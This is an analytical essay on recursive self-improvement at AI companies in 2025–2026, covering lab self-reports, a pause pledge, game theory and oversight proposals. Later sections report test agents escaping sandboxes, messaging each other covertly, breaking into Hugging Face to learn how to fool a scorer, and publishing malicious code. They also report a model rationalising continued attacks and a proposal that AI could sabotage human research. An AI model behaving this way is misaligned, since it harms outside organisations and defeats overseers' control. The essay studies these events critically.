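In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. People could still approve each new model the automated researcher produced, as Altman had wanted in 2015, but OpenAI set this goal before any government had adopted his rule. In December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards the 2028 goal.

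Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has already slightly shortened the training of Google's own models. Since 2024, the company's safety framework has listed machine-learning research among the AI abilities that could require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic discussed the subject at greatest length in June 2026. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that full recursive self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They describe three possible futures:

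- Progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement does not come from more computing power, or because chips and electricity run short.
- AI does most of the work of development, while people still choose the direction and judge the results.
- AI systems design their own successors, and people mostly check what they do.

They think the first is unlikely and that the evidence points to the second. In the third, they are least certain about alignment. Models might solve it, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound with each generation until people lost control.

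Favaro and Clark are more cautious about how fast the rest of the world would change. They note that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, so people might feel the effects only as fast as such bottlenecks allow. Conitzer infers that they expect something much less spectacular than one outcome his working group had in mind, AI whose thinking people cannot follow.

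### The companies' own figures

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

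Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic also gave AI agents the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over reliably to full-sized models.

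Choosing what to do next seems harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a wrong choice, asked its models for a next step, and had another model compare each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with rates of 64 and 20 per cent would do better than the researcher 42 per cent of the time.

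Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises. It was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

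Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions that OpenAI also published an update that month. OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its research-intern goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code.

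All these figures are self-reported, and the companies chose what to count. Anthropic is the only one whose progress an outside group has examined in comparable depth. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. Its main measure was an index that combines scores on many tests. The Indian Express reports that, on this index, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

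| Measure | Value | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80 per cent | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Research and development that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26 per cent | Anthropic |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed-up, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal staff polls, reported by METR |
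| Improvement of models, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Staff could be right about their own work even though the whole company is only about twice as fast. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers.

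Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied the company's speed by about 1.7. This helps reconcile METR's result with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

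Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made checking harder but said that full disclosure risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. Szilard defended secrecy about neutrons on similar grounds. Unlike Szilard in 1939, Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influences the company's decisions.

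### The pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy divided models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each, and Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready. Clune's essay lacks this kind of stopping rule. For over two years, Anthropic's supporters could cite the policy as proof that the company's concern about AI would constrain its actions.

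Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

Anthropic argued in June that if one laboratory pauses alone, another takes the lead and the world gains little time. This argument also serves as a defence of the change. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to work, several laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The laboratories would also have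 to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the offer wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" and that there was no chance of a slowdown. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether the offer is sincere, but it requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds a way to verify a pause. The 2023 pledge could have set the company back a great deal, so it was much better evidence of what concern would make the company do. Anthropic gave up that pledge while competition was intense and models were improving quickly, as people who think incentives decide what companies do would have predicted.

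The policy has also included a threshold for AI that causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. An earlier version of the policy defined the threshold as two years' worth of progress in one year, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. METR's comparison starts in March 2024, and METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the current policy still uses the older period, progress that has doubled by METR's measure may not have doubled by Anthropic's. McCandlish promised a report on where the company is relative to the threshold.

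### Did concern speed up the race?

One view is that people who feared advanced AI did more than anyone to bring it about, by drawing talent and money into building it. Altman founded OpenAI partly to avoid leaving AI to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do the same work more safely. Each new company added to the competition. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had helped push OpenAI to release ChatGPT quickly the year before. If so, Anthropic, which was holding its own model back for safety reasons, may have hastened the release that started the commercial race.

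Some of the most important technical steps also came from people worried about AI. In 2020 McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as they grow, which gave companies a reason to spend heavily on larger ones. People doing safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train models using human judgements, which later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a mass audience.

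The other view is that the race would have happened without these companies. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 while trying to improve translation. In 2021, Google had a capable but unreleased chatbot. Chips were getting cheaper, and Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek built strong models, though neither was founded out of concern about catastrophe. On this view, the companies that were founded out of concern mainly changed how developers behave. Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced similar frameworks within a year. Anthropic also let METR see data that no law required it to share.

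Concern about AI has led to some safety work, but it is a small part of these companies' research. In one sample week in July 2026, safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to Mint. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12 per cent. It is hard to judge whether these shares are high without the same figures from a company that was not founded out of concern about AI.

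These companies can both speed up safety work and bring dangerous AI sooner, so their overall effect depends on which of the two is larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world would have had ten years to prepare for dangerous AI without these companies and has seven with them. Safety work would have to go at least 43 per cent faster to make up for the three lost years. That seems easily possible, since very few people worked on AI safety in 2015. But some preparation, such as writing treaties, may depend more on time than on the number of researchers.

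Several kinds of evidence could distinguish between the two views. Internal documents from Google, Meta and others before 2020 could show whether anyone was already planning to spend heavily on larger language models. If so, concern brought the models forward by months, and if not, perhaps by years. The time between OpenAI's models and the first imitations is weaker evidence, because the imitators knew that the method worked. Investors' records from 2015 to 2021 could show whether their money would otherwise have gone to another AI company or to something unrelated. To assess the benefits, one could compare worried and unworried companies of similar size on their safety spending, the problems they disclosed and the products they delayed to their own disadvantage.

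I think concern about AI probably brought the public race forward by a year or two, and the underlying technology by less. Google already had the main design and much of the talent, but OpenAI made the case for scale and then showed that the public would use the result. This estimate could easily be wrong, because we can't observe how the decade would have gone without these companies.

### Conitzer's two players

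The argument for continuing is nearly always that somebody else will do it anyway. How good that argument is depends on the size of the risk and on whether a second developer adds to it. Conitzer analyzed this with a simple game in which two players, which may be companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement.

A player who starts gains a benefit of 1. Each process a player starts does expected damage r to both players. (This r is unrelated to the earlier r for recognition.) If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

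When r = 3/4, a player whose rival starts gets −1/2 by starting too and −3/4 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the player gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by holding back. Starting is better either way, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both start and each loses 1/2, although both could have had 0. Both players already know exactly how great the danger is, so telling them about it again would change nothing. They need an agreement that each can enforce.

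When damage adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the level of risk, r, is between 1/2 and 1. At r = 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2. At r = 3/2, starting harms a player more than it benefits them, whatever the rival does, so two players who understand the risk both hold back without any agreement.

Conitzer then considers the opposite assumption, that a second process adds no damage. This would be right if recursive self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did, no matter who started it, and nobody knew which. Under this assumption, each player gets 1 − r when both start.

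| One player's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if damage adds up, r = 3/4 | Payoff if it does not, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Start | Hold back | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Hold back | Start | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, as in the earlier example of two companies, holding back is better if the rival holds back (0 against −1/2), and starting is better if the rival starts (−1/2 against −3/2). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both players do best if both cooperate, but each will cooperate only if they expect the other to.

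The outcome therefore depends on whether each player trusts the other to hold back. Suppose a player thinks the rival will start with probability p. Starting gives −1/2 for certain, while holding back gives −3/2 × p on average, so starting is better once p exceeds one in three. In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/r. At r = 10, a player should start only if at least 90 per cent sure that the rival will. Awareness of the risk can therefore help a good deal in this version, because a player who thinks the danger is greater must be more certain that the rival will start before starting too. Verification also helps, by lowering p. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do so makes sense for a player in this game, but both players can also continue because they accept its argument that stopping alone achieves little.

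Conitzer illustrates the game with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and a candle lit by either one would be enough to burn the whole house down. If each expects the other to light candles, each may as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could end up in this absurd position by habit, if they had always lit tiny candles and then only very large ones were for sale. Developers have pushed ahead with every earlier AI method, so they expect each other to push ahead with this one.

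He thinks the real situation is somewhere between his two assumptions. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1 and a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, nobody who understands the danger should start.

The model leaves out some of the hardest parts of the real situation. It assumes that both players agree on r, but Altman, LeCun and Yudkowsky would not. A player who believes that r is 1/4 will start regardless. If a second process adds no damage, even a very frightened rival then does better by starting too. Conitzer also acknowledges that there may be no single decision to start. Developers could create one by agreeing on a red line, but many of the researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed doubted that anyone could draw it.

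### Who checks the work when AI does it

When AI does most of the research, the first person who could notice a danger may not be looking at the work. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 of the month's billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Nobody could check this much work without automation, but people see only what other software has selected for them.

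People also slow the agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. A company racing its competitors has a reason to shorten that wait.

Bodkin and colleagues fear that researchers will approve work they no longer understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who learned a new code library with AI help understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues found that people were submitting more code to leading open-source AI projects while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

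Their remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains a model.
2. The people responsible explain it without help from AI. Between them, they must thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and how they produced it, and they must know the main findings well. They need not explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what anyone in the field understands.
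3. If they fail, they stop developing that work, and the company holds back any release that depends on it until they can explain it.
4. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases.

The auditors would look at only a sample of projects. If a company's staff did not understand 10 per cent of its projects, an audit of 20 random projects would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the share were 1 per cent, the chance would be only 18 per cent. Such audits are therefore good at detecting a general decline in understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous project. Researchers could also learn the answers from the AI that did the work, and they might then pass even if its account were wrong.

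Still, this proposal fits the problem better than a general question about social impact. Altman wanted a person to intervene in each round of self-improvement, and in 2024 an international group of scientists said that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless without understanding. If only one company adopted the audits, it would slow down somewhat relative to its rivals, and so face the same incentives that ended Anthropic's pledge to pause.

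### Whether an AI would see the danger itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, suggests that the AI itself might recognise the risk of self-improvement. He starts from the usual arguments that a highly capable AI would threaten people, because its goals may differ from theirs and because of instrumental convergence. He argues that an improved AI would, for the same reasons, threaten the AI that built it, so a system that understood this would refuse to build a successor until it knew how to align one.

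Salib gives two reasons why an AI's attempt to pass on its goal by copying it could fail. First, if the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible itself, a copy with the same goal is a competitor. Second, systems often learn something other than the goal their designers set. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI that had learned a goal this way might not know exactly what it valued, and so could not reliably give its successor the same goal.

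The outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognizing this risk, improving itself, and aligning a better system. Salib thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and alignment is the hardest, since nobody has solved it. AI would therefore recognize the risk before it could safely improve itself, and progress would level off at around human ability if the decision were left to the AI. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, an AI could improve itself safely, but people would probably also have solved alignment by then.

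Competition might push AI systems to improve themselves anyway, as it pushes companies. Salib thinks AI systems could cooperate more easily than people, because there might be only a few of them and they might be able to show each other their code. They might even stop human researchers from building better systems by corrupting data or adding faults to programs. He presents this as a possible way for humanity to avoid superintelligence, but people would also have lost control of the research.

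Salib's argument applies to an AI that has its own goals and decides for itself whether to improve. Salib explicitly excludes systems that people use as tools to improve AI, which is closer to how companies work now. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code because its builders told it to, and nothing in its results suggests that it considered what a successor might want. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't refute Salib's prediction of a plateau, because people still direct the work there.

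His evidence that AI can recognize the risk is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4 could explain the arguments when he asked, but Bengio could have done the same in 2019, four years before he applied them to his own work. A better test would be whether a model mentions the danger unprompted when asked to help build its successor, and whether more capable models do so more often. If a model objected by quietly doing the work badly, the people responsible would notice only if they understood the work well enough.

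## What the incidents of 2026 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but by the end of August both it and OpenAI had paused some of their training for weeks. In between, the public learned that AI agents being tested at both companies had broken into other organisations' computers. This sequence allows a rough comparison between the effect of real events and that of years of argument. It is only rough because the same people had been exposed to both.

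### The break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and it had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents found flaws in a server that supplied them with software, and they used the server to leave messages for each other and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.

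METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed the agents' behaviour together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they had read a paper on the test and expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave in their working notes for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's scorer had no check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

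OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic started searching the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the tests. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

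A further search in August found a seventh run, from January. Before July, Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of such records. If it had randomly picked 5 per cent of the runs, it would have had about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of the six found earlier, and the reviewer would still have had to notice what was wrong. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

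This is good evidence that an incident can prompt people to check for a problem when arguments had not. Anthropic had held some of the records for months and needed no new theory to understand them, but it didn't examine them until two days after a rival admitted to a similar failure. In the following weeks, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

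### What people had foreseen

Safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years, and people had often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist, as Fortune (2026) recalled the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Researchers had known for at least a decade that AI systems may cheat to get a reward. OpenAI illustrates this with an old boat-racing program that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues measured how often a self-improving program bypassed its sandbox.

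Some of the agents at Hugging Face also behaved much as instrumental convergence predicts. They stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, information and credentials that might help the whole group.

The form and severity of the behaviour surprised the companies, much as the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had surprised its designers. OpenAI had not expected agents in separate tests to communicate, and thinks they may have learned to do so from training in which it let agents work together. Anthropic had described milder forms of the misbehaviour in the documents it publishes with new models. But its testing before release had not revealed anything this severe, and it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

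Anthropic had the records but still took weeks to settle on an explanation. In July it called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and says the company relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

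The first explanation was also more comfortable for Anthropic, because it could fix a faulty internet setting in a day. The company attributes its mistake to haste. It deserves some credit for publishing a correction that made its own model look worse.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report:

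- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents that were using the software server to communicate and to move through the network, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and made repairs.
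- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. The agents had a new message board the next day.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected the agents with Hugging Face.

The leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered, although others at the company had seen it. The European Environment Agency calls this institutional ignorance. Raising every employee's awareness of AI risk might not have helped much, because the leaders lacked a specific fact that their colleagues knew.

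OpenAI also already had automated monitors that read the reasoning models write out as they work. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these tests. When it later tried its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes months of security work and acknowledges that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. Both companies saw tests as a way to learn about danger and gave too little thought to the risks of running them.

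The choice of tasks made this worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. During training, OpenAI had also sometimes unknowingly rewarded agents for getting answers by improper means.

Most of what outsiders know about these organisational failures comes from OpenAI itself. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which left out the warnings of May and June. Their agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. METR has since argued for investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes and check whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder says such investigations could take weeks or months. Anthropic has signed an agreement for a wider investigation of its own incidents. The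 investigation will initially last eight weeks, and employees may share confidential information.

### Does "normalisation of deviance" fit?

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, and they began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated small departures from a standard come to seem acceptable because nothing terrible follows.

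A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Challenger* was destroyed on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. If every flight had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 38 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

Before the summer's incidents, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* summarises the idea as organisations getting away with relaxed standards until the unsafe attitude becomes part of their culture. Vaughan's own account is less accusatory, because she found that the *Challenger* engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules.

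At OpenAI, the decision of 27 June fits Vaughan's idea best. Staff knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended, and they let the test continue. Cheating by models was so familiar by then that one more case may have seemed routine. But the idea applies only to a group that sees such departures repeatedly and gets used to them. The leaders on 5 July hardly knew about the message board, so they had not got used to it.

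The idea fits one part of Anthropic's account better. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could check them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, so the faults stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers seem to have grown used to the warnings under pressure, though they may just have been overloaded. But the company did not accept the faults indefinitely, and in April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for repair.

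A simpler explanation for much of what went wrong is that the precautions stayed the same while the models improved. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with a much weaker model, which could have done little with an internet connection left open by mistake. The same mistake became dangerous with Mythos 5, even if nobody had relaxed any rules. Recursive self-improvement would make this problem worse, because each new system could make the existing precautions less adequate before anyone had reason to review them.

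### What the companies stopped, and for how long

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Some safety experts thought OpenAI should already have done more, and told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached a threshold at which the company's own policy required it to pause their development.

On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the release of its next model, Astra. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing a model of its own because of that model's ability to hack. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs and tests continued (Fortune,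 2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Nolan (2026), it was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Most of this training had restarted by the time the company announced the pause.

| What stopped | How long | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From 23 July; running again by 31 August | Other research |
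| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Training in other environments |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| The release of Astra | 27 days from the announcement of the delay | Work on its safeguards |

OpenAI gave the date of the restart in its September post *Path to Astra*. None of these pauses kept a product off the market for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

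OpenAI's second round of pauses went further. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions again on 20 September, and OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The shelved release is the strongest evidence that events changed OpenAI's conduct, because the company held back a nearly finished product it could have sold.

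Some changes in procedure may matter more than the pauses. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the approach taken in June, when the people on call looked for a reason to stop the test rather than a reason to let it continue. The US Environmental Protection Agency made a similar change for leaded petrol.

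Other changes at OpenAI may have weakened its oversight. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems among several recent departures. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) says OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. The OECD summary is weak evidence because it is AI-generated, and reassigning the work doesn't necessarily reduce it.

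### How much the incidents caused

The timing suggests that the break-ins brought about pauses that argument had failed to produce, but they were not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as one reason for the company's pause. The other is early evidence that Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had defined that level years earlier, in response to arguments about dangers that had not yet appeared. Without those arguments, it might have had no threshold to judge Astra against and no monitors to extend to its tests.

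Anthropic had also stopped work before July because of problems it found in its own models. In February it discarded three days of training after a model started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The company's report covered only the period to 15 July, so it would probably have raised the estimate even without the incidents.

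The companies' incentives had also changed. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, other states asked it to preserve documents, and members of Congress questioned Anthropic. Such pressure gives a company reasons to pause even if nobody there has changed their mind about the danger. The two companies also paused at around the same time, so each risked losing less ground to the other. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed its pause and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios doubted that they could do so under market pressure.

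### Letters, essays and a joint warning

By the end of August, many of Anthropic's staff and some of its senior leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for greater coordination on the speed of AI development, which no company could achieve alone. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is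 right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security.

The most direct warning about self-improvement came on 28 September, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on the intelligence explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports the paper's main estimate that once AI reaches expert level in research, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. In one scenario, a year's progress would take weeks. The group says such an explosion is far from certain, because limits on computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research,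 and to have ways to slow or pause it.

Pachocki's and Clark's signatures show that people near the top of both companies recognise the danger, but signing a statement requires little of the companies. Bringing in outside evaluators would change how the companies act, provided that the evaluators could report what they found. Evaluators can only report a danger, however, so somebody else must have the power to stop the work. On the same day as the paper, several heads of state called for international control of advanced AI. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that on-site inspectors were an excellent first step but that oversight had to be independent and binding.

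### Objections from both sides

Some people thought the alarm over Hugging Face was excessive. One of them told the technology newsletter Platformer that the only intent in such a system comes from the prompt that starts it. There is a reasonable case for this view, since the companies had told their models to hack, with safeguards off. In a similar test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make attacks on its infrastructure over 100 times rarer. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect faults to appear in small jobs before anyone trusts AI with large ones, could also point out that the damage was limited.

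In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's testing did not find the fault in time. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. The prompt doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued, while others refused to take part. Repairs have helped only partly so far. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's newer models did so about 30 per cent. The fault is evidently harder to remove than an open internet connection, though the simulation may not predict behaviour in real systems.

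Other critics thought the companies had changed too little. Jacob Coxon complained in September that Anthropic was racing. The first pauses came before his complaint and are some evidence against it, but none of these measures restricted the automation of AI research itself, which is evidence for it.

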